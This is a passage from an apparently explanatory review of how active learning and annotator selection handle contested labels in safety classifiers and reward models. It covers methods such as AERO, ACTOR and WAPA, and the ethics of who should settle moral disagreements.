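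Without the filter, the chatbot's results were almost the same for most of training and slightly worse towards the end. The filter reduced the number of training pairs by about 5.5%. The reduction was small partly because AERO drops a prompt only when no acceptable pair of replies is left, and with 20 replies to choose from, it can usually find another pair. For a question about abortion, it might discard two replies that take opposite sides and compare a well-written reply with a clumsy one. The prompt would then get a label that gives no information about the disputed part of the question.

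More importantly, these experiments couldn't show whether the filter detects human disagreement, because the only annotator was a reward model called Skywork, which always labels the same pair the same way. When the heads predicted a near-tie, either Skywork's scores were close or the heads had not yet learned to predict Skywork's labels.

The number of discarded pairs suggests that much of the uncertainty the filter caught was ignorance. Singhal and colleagues turned the filter on after eight rounds, and it removed many more pairs at first than it did later, when the number settled at 5 to 10 per round by about round 30. Skywork had not become more decisive, but the heads had learned to predict its preferences better. Singhal and colleagues add that the chatbot's replies may also have become easier to tell apart. A filter meant to remove irreducible uncertainty should not depend this much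 on how long the model has trained.

### The case for filtering

If a classifier already predicts correctly how annotators split over a joke, another label on it adds little. It also exposes an annotator to more offensive text, a concern that Baumler and colleagues take seriously. Filtering out contested items also reduces the influence of the annotator pool. By the running estimate, between 2% and 6% of labels collected through uncertainty sampling depend on who was asked. A filter that actually removed contested items would bring this share close to zero.

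Two studies report that leaving out ambiguous comparisons produces better reward models. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted pairs from a public dataset of conversations into robust, non-robust and ambiguous. A chatbot scored higher when its reward model was trained on only the robust pairs rather than on all of them. However, the scores came from another reward model, and a chatbot could score well while handling disputed questions in a way that many people dislike.

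In simulated comparisons, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) replaced the true probability of preferring one option with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 for between 10% and 80% of the data. The more data it altered, the worse the fitted reward model was at choosing the better option. The paper takes this as support for filtering out ambiguous comparisons, especially where judgements are subjective. But the alteration erased a right answer that the unaltered test data still contained, so the simulation resembles careless labelling. When people are split 50–50, a label share near 0.5 is correct and a reward model should learn it.

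There is some evidence that avoiding near-ties makes training more stable. The method that Oh and colleagues tested picks pairs with a large difference in reward, so its effect is similar to that of AERO's filter. With random selection, a small Gemma model sometimes collapsed during training on harmlessness, losing an average of 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points on general benchmarks, depending on which reward model supplied the labels. With active selection, the average change was under half a point. The benefit was much smaller for the other models they trained. The method also selects prompts, so avoiding near-ties may not be what prevented the collapses.

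### What happens to questions left out

A chatbot has to respond to contested questions whether or not anyone labelled them. If the human feedback leaves them out, its behaviour on them comes from its other training data.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show how much a reward model's values can depend on the pretrained model it is built on. They had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Meta's Llama scored words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", higher than the Gemma models did. Among the ten top-scoring words, the Gemma models averaged five about relationships and none about achievement,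 while the Llama models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The difference already existed in the language models before preference training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the two families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. A developer who drops contested comparisons to avoid imposing the annotators' values may therefore end up with values from the text and earlier training that shaped the base model. No one chose those values for this purpose, and it is harder to find out whose they are.

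The same study also gives a reason to doubt that adding contested comparisons back would solve the problem, since these reward models kept their leanings even after training on large preference datasets. However, one-word answers differ from real disputes about policy or morality. Christian and colleagues also did not test what happens when contested pairs are removed, but they do show that missing labels don't leave a model neutral.

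The consequences are more direct for a safety classifier, because the company blocks any reply that scores above a threshold, including contested replies that have no labels. If similar replies were kept in training with soft labels, the classifier could at least learn that people disagree about them and send such replies to a human reviewer. Dropping contested items from training makes this harder.

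### When the model is confident

All of these methods except DAAL infer disagreement from the models' predictions, so they can't detect it where the models are confident. The advice about disciplining a dog divides people evenly, but every model gives it a 2% chance of being unsafe. Its entropy in AERO's units is 0.10, far below the threshold of 0.6, so it passes the filter as a clear case, and its BALD score is zero. If people are just as divided over a pair of chatbot replies but the models are confident, all 20 heads vote for the same reply and the committee labels the comparison without human input.

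AERO's committee often disagreed with Skywork, the only judge in the experiment, even on the pairs where the committee was surest. Singhal and colleagues compared 6,381 of the committee's labels for these pairs with Skywork's, and 76.4% matched. With human annotators, some of these confident labels would concern contested questions, and the developer would have no sign of it.

This is a realistic worry for moral dilemmas, since language models often give a single verdict where people are split. A filter would then remove the disputes the model detects and keep the ones it misses, labelled with the model's default answer.

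Better committees would help only if their members made different mistakes. Buying several labels for a random sample of items, including ones the model is sure about, is more reliable. DAAL does this at the start, and ShieldGemma took a step in this direction by keeping some confidently scored texts. But random sampling is expensive. If 10% of a chatbot's replies are contested, a random sample of 100 contains about ten contested replies, and perhaps one or two of those concern religion. That is too few for an entropy predictor to learn much about religious jokes. Getting 50 contested replies would take about 500 items, or 2,500 labels at five per item, before active learning began.

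The makeup of the annotator pool also affects which replies the filter removes as contested. In the earlier example, 10% of White and 90% of Black annotators would mark the reply unsafe. If the pool is half White and half Black, the classifier predicts an even split and the filter removes the reply. If the pool is 80% White and 20% Black, the classifier predicts that 26% of annotators would mark the reply unsafe. The entropy of that prediction is 0.57, so the filter keeps the reply, and a majority vote labels it safe.

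## Choosing the annotators as well as the items

The acquisition functions described so far choose an item and leave the annotator to chance. When two groups disagree about a reply, the next label depends mostly on who gives it. Some methods therefore choose the annotator too. They either score every pairing of an item with a person, or pick the item first and then someone to label it.

### One prediction per annotator

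*ACTOR* (2023) gives a language model a separate head for each annotator. The method needs to know who gave each label, because each head learns from its own annotator's labels. For a new text, every head predicts what its annotator would say. The researchers compared random selection with four ways of turning these predictions into a score:

- Individual-level entropy is the entropy of one head's prediction. The developer queries the text and annotator with the highest value.
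- Group-level entropy adds up all the heads' scores for each label, converts the totals into probabilities and takes their entropy.
- Vote variance measures how much the heads' predicted labels differ.
- The mixed score is the sum of the individual-level and group-level entropies.

Group-level entropy has the same weakness as ordinary predictive entropy. If half of the heads confidently predict "unsafe" for the joke about a religion and the other half "safe", their scores cancel out and the method keeps selecting the joke, however well the model has learned each annotator's view. Individual-level entropy would be low for the joke because each head is confident, so a method using it would select other texts.

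The researchers recommend group-level entropy, which worked fairly well on both of their datasets but chooses items, not annotators. In preliminary tests, asking every available annotator generally worked better than asking one at random, so they did that in the main experiments. Individual-level entropy does choose annotators, but it performed well on only one of the datasets.

That dataset had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with 18 annotators and at least three labels per post. The other had 1,120 tweets about Brexit, all labelled by the same six people. The reported saving of up to 70% of the labelling budget comes from learning curves that flattened after about 25 of 90 rounds. In the paper's example, vote variance had by then reached an F1 score of 52.3 on majority labels, about 6% lower than the 55.8 from training on everything. On the Gab posts, random selection predicted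 the majority label about as well as the other methods did, so the saving there came from stopping early rather than from the selection method.

The separate heads were more clearly useful for estimating how much annotators disagreed. Variation between the heads' predictions tracked this disagreement much better than a single-head model's confidence did, even when the labels were selected at random.

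Each head needs many labels from one person, who also has to remain available. The Gab annotators supplied at least 4,600 labels each on average, but many crowdsourced datasets have far fewer per person. In one collection of 50,000 social media comments, some 8,000 annotators gave about 19 labels each, far too few to train a head. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster. This predicted labels better than either majority voting or one model per annotator, and it took fewer resources to train. Clusters would also make choosing annotators more practical, since a developer could replace someone who leaves with another member of the same cluster.

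### Looking for dissenters

In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024), van der Meer, Falk and colleagues choose the items at random or by predictive entropy, then pick one annotator for each item. They compared a random choice of annotator with three strategies:

- Label minority finds the least common label so far and asks the person who has used it most.
- Semantic diversity asks the person whose earlier texts least resemble the new one.
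- Representation diversity builds a profile of each person from their texts and labels, then asks whoever is least like the other available annotators.

The inspiration is the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. Here the worst-off are the tenth of annotators whose labels the model predicts worst. The table gives results for the 990 DICES conversations, with items chosen at random. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon measure used for DAAL, so lower is better. The saving is the share of labels not yet requested when the model best fitted its validation data.

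| Whom the system asks | Divergence from the overall spread of labels | Divergence for the worst-predicted tenth | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 0.100 | 0.453 | 36.8% |
| Label minority | 0.101 | 0.450 | 32.7% |
| Semantic diversity | 0.103 | 0.447 | 35.5% |
| Representation diversity | 0.142 | 0.370 | 30.0% |
| All of an item's annotators at once | 0.112 | 0.425 | 0.1% |

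Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their approach needs fewer labels and represents minorities better. It does need fewer labels, but that is because it collects them one at a time instead of about 70 at once. In this comparison, choosing annotators at random saved more labels than any of the three strategies. Only representation diversity made much difference to the worst-predicted tenth of annotators, and it fit the overall spread of labels 42% worse than random choice did.

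Some conflict between these two measures is unavoidable. If 90% of annotators call a reply unsafe, an accurate model predicts 90%. Its divergence is 0.05 bits for someone in the majority and 0.76 for a dissenter. A model that wrongly predicts an even split has a divergence of 0.31 bits for everyone, so it does better on the worst-off measure.

Uncertainty sampling could contribute almost nothing to the DICES result. Each round collected one label for each of the roughly 790 training conversations, so both ways of choosing items selected all of them. In the hate speech data, where the choice did matter, selecting uncertain items saved 3–8% of the labels on the Dehumanize task, while selecting random items saved 50–63%. Baumler and colleagues also had trouble with entropy sampling on this attribute.

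Looking for dissenters can also make an item seem more contested than it is. Van der Meer and colleagues sorted the DICES conversations into low, medium and high disagreement, then checked how often the collected labels put a conversation in the right category. Towards the end of the process, the labels did so for 64% of conversations with random annotators, 57% with label minority and 17% with representation diversity. The minority-seeking strategies raised disagreement quickly at first, which helped when each conversation had few labels, but later they overstated it.

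The strategies need a large and varied pool of annotators. DICES had about 70 per conversation. The study's other two datasets, on hate speech and moral values in tweets, had three or four per text, and the choice of annotator made little difference. The researchers simulated all annotation with stored labels, so they could choose only people who had already labelled a given text. A live project with the same pool would have more annotators to choose from for each text.

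A strategy that rewards unusual labels may also favour someone who picks them carelessly. Other work on choosing annotators risks mistaking real dissent for confusion. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which takes annotators' mood and fatigue into account, repeats a guideline that people who often disagree with others "may be confused or unreliable", though it adds that frequent disagreement can mean the task is subjective. Distinguishing dissent from confusion requires the repeat labels or undisputed test items described earlier.

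### Expected information and "rationality"

When annotators compare two replies, a joint design looks for the comparison and the annotator that together would reveal the most about the reward model. In an earlier paper than their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a "rationality" parameter, β, which can differ by topic. If reply a leads reply b by Δ in reward, the annotator prefers a with probability

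P = σ(βΔ).

Someone with β = 0 flips a coin, and someone with a very high β nearly always picks the reply with the higher reward. The reward itself is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the reply, and the aim is to learn the weights. Let z be the difference between the two replies' features, and let H be a matrix that records the information collected so far. The design selects the pairing of comparison and annotator with the highest

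β² P(1 − P) × zᵀH⁻¹z.

The selection rule, called D-optimal design, shrinks the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. The factor zᵀH⁻¹z in its score is large when the replies differ in ways that earlier comparisons have not covered. The table shows the rest of the score, β² P(1 − P), which depends on the annotator.

| Annotator's β | Predicted tie (Δ = 0) | Clear lead (Δ = 1) |
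|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.28 |

When one reply has a clear lead, the annotator with β = 4 is less informative than the one with β = 2, because someone who almost always picks the better reply reveals little about how much better it is. Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational annotator is not always the best one to ask, and they suggest including non-lawyers when comparing answers about law. Their proof shows that some inconsistency can be useful, but not that other perspectives are. Uncertainty sampling also selects predicted ties, and on those the most rational annotator is always the most informative.

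The design assumes that everyone shares one reward function, so it must treat different values as low rationality. Suppose every comparison has a lead of 1 according to the majority's values. A member of the majority who makes a mistake on one comparison in ten gets β = ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. An annotator who never makes a mistake, but whose values reverse a quarter of the comparisons, gets ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. On a predicted tie, the careless member of the majority scores four times as high. An annotator whose values reverse half of the comparisons gets β = 0, the same as someone who answers at random, and the system never asks that person again.

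Reliability models such as MACE make a similar mistake, but they give less weight to labels the developer already has, whereas in a joint design the developer never gets the dissenter's label. Letting β vary by topic may make this worse for value questions. An annotator with minority views on abortion would have a high β for recipes but a low one for abortion, where the missing perspective matters most.

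Liu and colleagues tested the design on the PRISM conversations, grouping participants into 14 clusters and questions into 22 topics. They estimated β from existing comparisons, then simulated buying 5,000 more. They evaluated each reward model by having it choose among the two to four stored replies to each question, then averaging the scores, out of 100, that participants had given the chosen replies.

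| What the system selects | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The joint design beat random selection by half a point to one point, while choosing comparisons alone did worse than random, which is some evidence that choosing annotators helps. But the researchers report only averages, so the gain could have gone entirely to people who share the majority's views.

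Alternatively, the reward itself can depend on the annotator. In their later survey, Liu and colleagues describe models in which the weight on each feature varies with an annotator's characteristics, so two groups can reliably want opposite things. Collecting more labels does not settle which preferences such a model should estimate. They add that the developer must choose among average preferences, those of a subgroup, those of each person, or a compromise that holds up across groups.

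### Weighing who benefits

Gruber and colleagues point out that choosing an annotator now includes choosing between a person and a language model. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, first use a language model to predict every person's preference on every comparison. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), then selects which predictions to replace with the person's real answer.

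Each person i has a utility Uᵢ, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for that person in the training data. The word is a little misleading, because this utility measures how accurately the data represent someone's preferences, not how well off the person is. A purchased answer counts as having no error. WAPA tries to maximise the welfare function

J = Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ,

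where ε is a small constant, 0.5 in the main experiments. Two settings express the developer's priorities:

- γ is the weight wᵢ of someone in a designated group relative to everyone else's. With γ = 2, the same improvement counts double for members of the group.
- ρ controls the extra weight on poorly represented people. At ρ = 1 there is none, and lower values add more.

The developer can't know a guess's error before buying the answer. WAPA therefore asks three larger language models to predict the person's preference and treats their average, μ, as the true probability. If the original guess is p, the expected squared error is

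s = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The priority of a query is roughly s × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ−1). With ρ = −5, someone whose utility is 75% gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone at 85%, other things equal. Being in a designated group with γ = 2 doubles the priority, which outweighs that difference.

After each query, WAPA updates the person's utility and picks the query with the next-highest gain in welfare. Ding and colleagues prove that this maximises the *estimated* welfare for a given budget. The estimate can be badly wrong if all the models make the same mistake. Suppose they all predict a 95% chance that someone prefers a reply, when the true chance is 20%. WAPA's estimate of the expected squared error is 0.05, but the real figure is 0.72, so WAPA will probably leave the wrong prediction uncorrected.

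Most of WAPA's advantage comes from (p − μ)², the squared gap between the original model's prediction and the larger models' average. Scoring queries by this term alone changed average utility by at most 0.07 percentage points. WAPA therefore finds mistakes mainly by comparing the original model with larger models, rather than by using the original model's uncertainty.

### What WAPA achieved

The main experiments used invented user profiles, called synthetic personas, whose preferences were supplied by a language model. Ding and colleagues simulated collecting labels by revealing stored ones. In the African collection, for example, 77 personas had 612 comparisons each, and with a 20% budget the researchers revealed 9,424 of the 47,124 labels. They then trained a chatbot with DPO on the revealed labels and guesses for the rest, and measured how well it predicted preferences on new comparisons.

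The table shows what share of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels each method closed. All methods had a 20% budget, and WAPA and entropy used γ = 2 and ρ = −5. The figures for random selection, and for entropy on Llama, are calculated from the paper's reported scores.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, four collections | Llama-3.1-8B, two collections |
|---|---|---|
| WAPA | 75–86% | 29–33% |
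| Entropy | 40–49% | 26–28% |
| Random selection | 36–43% | 23–24% |

The Qwen result is impressive, but the gap was only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points of predictive utility. On Llama, where the gap was about 6 points, WAPA's lead over entropy nearly disappeared. Entropy was only slightly better than random selection on both models.

In a small test, 13 people ranked the Qwen chatbots' replies by how well they suited a persona's profile. On average, they ranked WAPA's replies above those from entropy and random selection, and about level with those from training on all the true labels. They were judging what would suit an invented person, so their rankings can't show whether real users would feel better represented.

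In another test, Ding and colleagues used real people's answers, from 3,130 respondents to American opinion surveys. The test measured the accuracy of the collected labels, not that of a trained model. With equal weights, WAPA had the highest average utility in all four regions, while entropy did worse than random selection in three of them.

### The cost to everyone else

With a fixed budget, extra labels for one group leave fewer for everyone else. Ding and colleagues designated a random tenth of the personas in each collection as the priority group. At ρ = 1, doubling the group's weight raised its utility in the training data by 9 to 10 percentage points, and more than a third of the budget went to the group. Average utility fell across all personas. It also fell for the worst-represented tenth, by about one to two points, judging from the reported differences between settings.

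Setting ρ to −5 softened this trade-off. Compared with equal weights and ρ = 1, the designated group still gained about 4 points, and the overall average fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. But the worst-represented tenth still lost 0.3 to 0.6 points in three of the four collections. The people a developer designates as important aren't necessarily those the AI labels represent worst.

These figures describe the training data, and the effects almost vanished in models trained on it. In the two collections where the researchers compared trained models, changing γ and ρ moved each measure of predictive utility by at most 0.13 points. At ρ = 1, doubling the designated group's weight made predictions for that group about 0.1 points worse. Buying more labels from a group therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will represent it better. This may be partly because the group was chosen at random.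 Its members had no particular values in common, so one member's labels would teach the model little about another's. A group with shared values, such as a religious minority, might benefit more, but the experiment didn't test this.

WAPA also better suits systems that can give different answers to people with opposed views. The trained chatbot can do this because it reads a user's profile, but a safety classifier has to give everyone the same answer.

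### Ten more labels for one joke

An example shows how much the rule for choosing annotators can affect the estimate. Suppose 30% of non-believers and 80% of believers would call a joke about a religion unsafe. Half of the target population are believers, so the developer is trying to estimate a share of 55%. Only 20% of the annotator pool are believers. The developer has 16 labels from non-believers and 4 from believers, and can afford ten more.

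The table compares four rules. The plain share is the expected proportion of "unsafe" labels without correction. The last two columns assume the developer weights the labels so that each group counts for half.

| Rule for the ten labels | Total from non-believers / believers | Plain share "unsafe" | Standard error with weights (points) | Chance of the wrong majority with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
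| No extra labels | 16 / 4 | 40% | 11.5 | 33% |
| Random draw from the pool (on average) | 24 / 6 | 40% | 9.4 | 30% |
| Quota of five from each group | 21 / 9 | 45% | 8.3 | 27% |
| Expected gain in precision | 16 / 14 | 53% | 7.8 | 26% |
| Expected information about one shared reward | 26 / 4 | 37% | 11.0 | 32% |

A random draw repeats the pool's imbalance. The quota balances the ten new labels but not the 20 old ones. The precision rule gives each label to the group where it most reduces the variance of the weighted estimate, which is

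¼ × (0.21/n₁ + 0.16/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labels from non-believers and believers. A fifth believer lowers 0.16/n₂ from 0.040 to 0.032, whereas a seventeenth non-believer lowers 0.21/n₁ only from 0.0131 to 0.0124. The next label therefore goes to a believer, and so do the other nine. The developer doesn't need to know the groups' opinions in advance, because assuming that both are evenly split gives the same allocation.

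The rule in the last row also maximises an expected gain, but it sends all ten labels to non-believers. This happens if the model predicts a near-tie and the shared reward reflects the majority of the pool, which makes believers appear less "rational". The extra labels then barely improve the estimate for the target population, and the plain share moves further from 55%.

WAPA's choice depends on how wrong the AI labels are. If the original model gives everyone a 35% chance of saying "unsafe", and the larger models correctly predict 30% for non-believers and 80% for believers, the expected error is 0.21 for non-believers and 0.36 for believers. With equal weights and ρ = 1, WAPA requests all ten labels from believers. If the developer prioritizes non-believers with γ = 2, the non-believers' score rises to 0.43 and WAPA requests all ten labels from them instead.

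Even the most precise allocation leaves about a one-in-four chance of getting the wrong majority, because 30 labels are too few to settle a 55–45 split. It also places a heavy burden on a small group. If the pool has 300 people and the developer buys ten extra labels for each of 500 such jokes about religion, each of the 60 believers would have to judge about 83 of them, compared with 17 under a random draw.

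## Who should settle contested value questions

Buying the ten extra labels from believers gives the developer a better estimate of what the target population thinks about the joke, but it doesn't settle whether that population's opinion should determine what the chatbot does.

### Recording opinions or applying a policy

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two purposes for labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, so the labels work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. They argue that most datasets are not clearly designed for either purpose.

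They illustrated the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, all of whom labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If every post divided annotators in the same proportion, these rates would mean a split of about 85–15 for personal opinions and 97–3 for detailed guidelines. The short definition did not improve agreement, apparently because people fell back on their own views. Since annotators were assigned to groups at random, those with detailed guidelines presumably held opinions as varied as everyone else's. Their high kappa shows that people can follow those guidelines, but it doesn't show that the guidelines are right.

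How useful another label on a contested item is depends on the purpose of the labels. Suppose ten annotators split 6–4 on the joke about a religion. In a descriptive project, 90 more labels cut the standard error of the "unsafe" share from 15 points to 5, but taking a majority vote afterwards would discard the share the project set out to measure. In a prescriptive project, a 6–4 split is a sign that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. More labels can correct for occasional mistakes but not for inadequate guidelines.

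*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied along with each label. If six annotators cite a rule against demeaning believers and four cite a rule permitting satire for the same item, the developer learns that the two rules conflict. Uncertainty sampling could be useful here, because a classifier trained on policy labels will often be uncertain where the policy is vague.

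Every policy has gaps, though, and annotators fill them with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse pool of annotators even for prescriptive work. They also point out that a written policy lets outsiders see and challenge the belief behind the labels. But somebody has to choose that belief, so the question becomes whether the policy's writers, rather than the annotators, have the standing to decide.

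### If moral questions have right answers

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a survey could measure opinion about the joke perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Relativists think moral truth depends on the standards of a person or group. Non-cognitivists think a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than a belief that could be true or false.

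The philosopher John Mackie, who denied that there are moral facts, gave the best-known argument from disagreement. He thought that moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life, and that this explains the differences better than distorted perceptions of objective values would. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that this explanation is compatible with moral facts. The argument needs another premise, usually that people could discover such facts under favourable conditions. Disagreement that would survive those conditions, which the entry calls "radical", then counts against the existence of moral facts.

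Researchers have described a "culture of honor" among white Americans in the South that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced it to settlers from herding economies, where a reputation for retaliation protected a family's cattle. John Doris and other philosophers argue that ignorance of the facts doesn't explain this moral difference between South and North, though they call the case tentative.

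In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) replies that ordinary error can explain most moral disagreement. Moral questions are hard, and people have a stake in the answers. If Peter Singer is right that we should give almost all our money to famine relief, nearly everyone has a strong motive not to believe him. Self-interest also explains why people argue more about morality than about mathematics. Enoch notes that it would be surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong while the North thought it acceptable. He doesn't expect factual education to end all disagreement, since a Nazi who learned the physiology of pain would probably remain a Nazi.

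Enoch argues for realism on the grounds that people can't sincerely deliberate about what to do without believing that there are truths about it. But a belief can be indispensable and still be false. Other realists point to growing agreement on questions such as slavery, but changes in ways of life might explain that agreement too.

Enoch's reply works well against the claim that disagreement refutes realism. It helps a developer much less, because self-interest can distort anyone's judgement, including the developer's. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that your belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. On that view, the question about the joke could have a right answer that no annotator knows. Critics object that the principle may undermine itself, since equally capable philosophers reject it.

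Some realists concede that certain disputes have no determinate answer. Enoch observes that both sides would then be mistaken, because each thinks there is one. A soft label of 0.5 on such a dispute would record a split between two groups who are both mistaken.

Whether a contested question has a right answer is also separate from who may impose one. People often infer from "we shouldn't be arrogant towards other cultures" that "neither side is right". Enoch criticises this inference because a reason to behave modestly isn't evidence about moral truth. The reverse inference fails too, since being right doesn't by itself give someone authority over everyone else. According to "public reason", a view in political philosophy, a government may coerce citizens only on principles that all of them could reasonably accept. A moral realist can hold this view and therefore want fair procedures for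 contested labels.

### What "irreducible" means for a moral dispute

A moral dispute is irreducible in the machine-learning sense if more labels cannot settle it. Better information or more careful thought might still settle it, in which case the dispute is not radical.

Suppose 50 of 100 annotators want the chatbot to refuse to write the joke. Forty of them believe that such jokes lead to attacks on believers, and ten think that mocking sacred things is wrong in itself. A thousand more labels would leave the entropy at 1 bit. But if the forty changed their minds after seeing good evidence that the jokes have no such effect, the split would become 90–10 and the entropy would fall to 0.47 bits. The uncertainty formula therefore can't show that a moral dispute is impossible to resolve, which fits Young's result about reducibility.

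A developer could test this by giving annotators the relevant evidence and asking again. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be radical disagreement, but isn't certain to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers don't agree on what counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking. Emotion, for example, may distort judgement or inform it. Agreement between labels also proves little, because Röttger and colleagues' guidelines produced it without needing to change annotators' minds.

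### Label variation as an end in itself

If there are no right answers, or if reasonable people may differ about them, the spread of opinion is worth recording. Researchers first treated this variation as noise to remove, then as a signal that could improve models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues for a third step, preserving the variation as an end in itself (in German, a *Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the pluralism of human values. The paper calls on developers to define a target population, publish each annotator's labels, and collect ratings as well as comparisons. Where only one decision is possible, it suggests following courts, which issue a single ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

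These proposals are sensible even if variation has no value in itself. A realist, too, should want to keep minority labels, because the minority may be right. Gruber and colleagues describe a compatible view in which there is one reality, annotations are different perspectives on it, and a distribution is a reasonable label.

The stronger claim is hardest to defend when a label expresses contempt. If an annotator labels a slur safe out of hatred for its target, the label adds variation but may not improve the dataset. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a non-negotiable moral floor should come before pluralism, and accepts that this would rule out many actual human preferences. The paper also acknowledges that leading pluralists accept some constraints, so the dispute is mostly about how high the floor should be and who sets it. Wherever it is set, a developer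 can record an opinion without training a chatbot to act on it.

### One request, six procedures

Suppose a user asks the chatbot to write a joke mocking a religion. As in the earlier example, 80% of believers and 30% of non-believers object, but believers now make up only 20% of the target population. The table compares six ways to decide whether the chatbot should comply.

| Procedure | Outcome | What someone must decide first |
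|---|---|---|
| Majority of a representative pool | Write the joke, by 60% to 40% | Which population counts |
| Extra weight for those affected | Refuse, if each believer counts as at least 2.7 people | Who is affected, and how much |
| Expert judgement | Depends on the experts | Which expertise is relevant |
| Deliberating panel | May change during discussion | Who takes part and what evidence they see |
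| Written policy | Depends on the rule about religious satire | Who writes the rule |
| Several views | A choice of replies, or an account of the dispute | Which views are reasonable |

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, choose the pool of annotators by starting from everyone the system will affect. Social choice is the theory of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. A majority vote of a representative pool treats people equally but ignores how strongly they feel. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give an example in which one reply is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but a rule that multiplies the values ranks the first reply higher (2 × 2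 against 3 × 1). One comparison per annotator can't provide the information such a rule needs, but two can, under certain assumptions about people's preferences. A developer who cares about intense objections may therefore do better to ask the same person again than to ask someone new.

One reason to give believers extra weight is that they are the ones being mocked. For similar reasons, researchers whom Röttger and colleagues cite asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. But people who want to criticise a religion, including former members, also have a stake. Unequal weights violate what social choice theorists call anonymity, the requirement that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that democratic norm should apply to AI feedback. They mention evaluators' experience and independence as reasons for breaking it,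 but not how much a decision affects the evaluators.

Voting also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. By reporting 0, the first evaluator pulls the average from 5 to 4, closer to their 3. Using the median removes this incentive because it is 6 whether they report 0 or 3, but their honest objection then has no effect.

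Experts can help with the factual part of the dispute, such as whether jokes like this lead to violence. Their authority on the moral part is more doubtful. Utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes actions right, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence of clear majority positions in several applied debates. In the DICES data, safety experts contradicted the crowd's majority on about a third of conversations, so the choice between experts and the public affects many labels.

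A deliberating panel is more likely than a poll to clear up disputes that rest on false beliefs. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on research into how to select citizens' assemblies, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* describes a language-model mediator that helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues. A panel could review a policy and its hardest cases, though it couldn't discuss thousands of replies. It should probably also publish its disagreements. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that deliberation should show real conflicts of value rather than smooth them over.

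A written policy gives users consistent treatment, but a group can have trouble writing a coherent one. Suppose three panel members vote on whether the chatbot should refuse jokes that demean believers, whether jokes about a religion's founder demean believers, and whether the chatbot should refuse jokes about a founder. One answers yes, yes, yes; another yes, no, no; and the third no, yes, no. Each member is consistent, but the majority answers, yes, yes, no, contradict each other. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that for all but simple problems, no rule can avoid such contradictions for every set of opinions while deciding each issue separately, treating people alike and meeting two other basic conditions. Somebody therefore has to edit the policy as a whole, which gives that person considerable power.

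The last procedure avoids choosing a single winner. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three versions of it:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. (The Overton window is the range of views that the public considers acceptable.)
- A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

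The first version suits a question such as "Is it wrong to mock a religion?" better than a request to write a joke mocking one. A steerable chatbot could write the joke for a satirical magazine and refuse in a primary school's app. A distributional chatbot would refuse 40% of the time, so two users with the same request could get different responses for no reason they could see.

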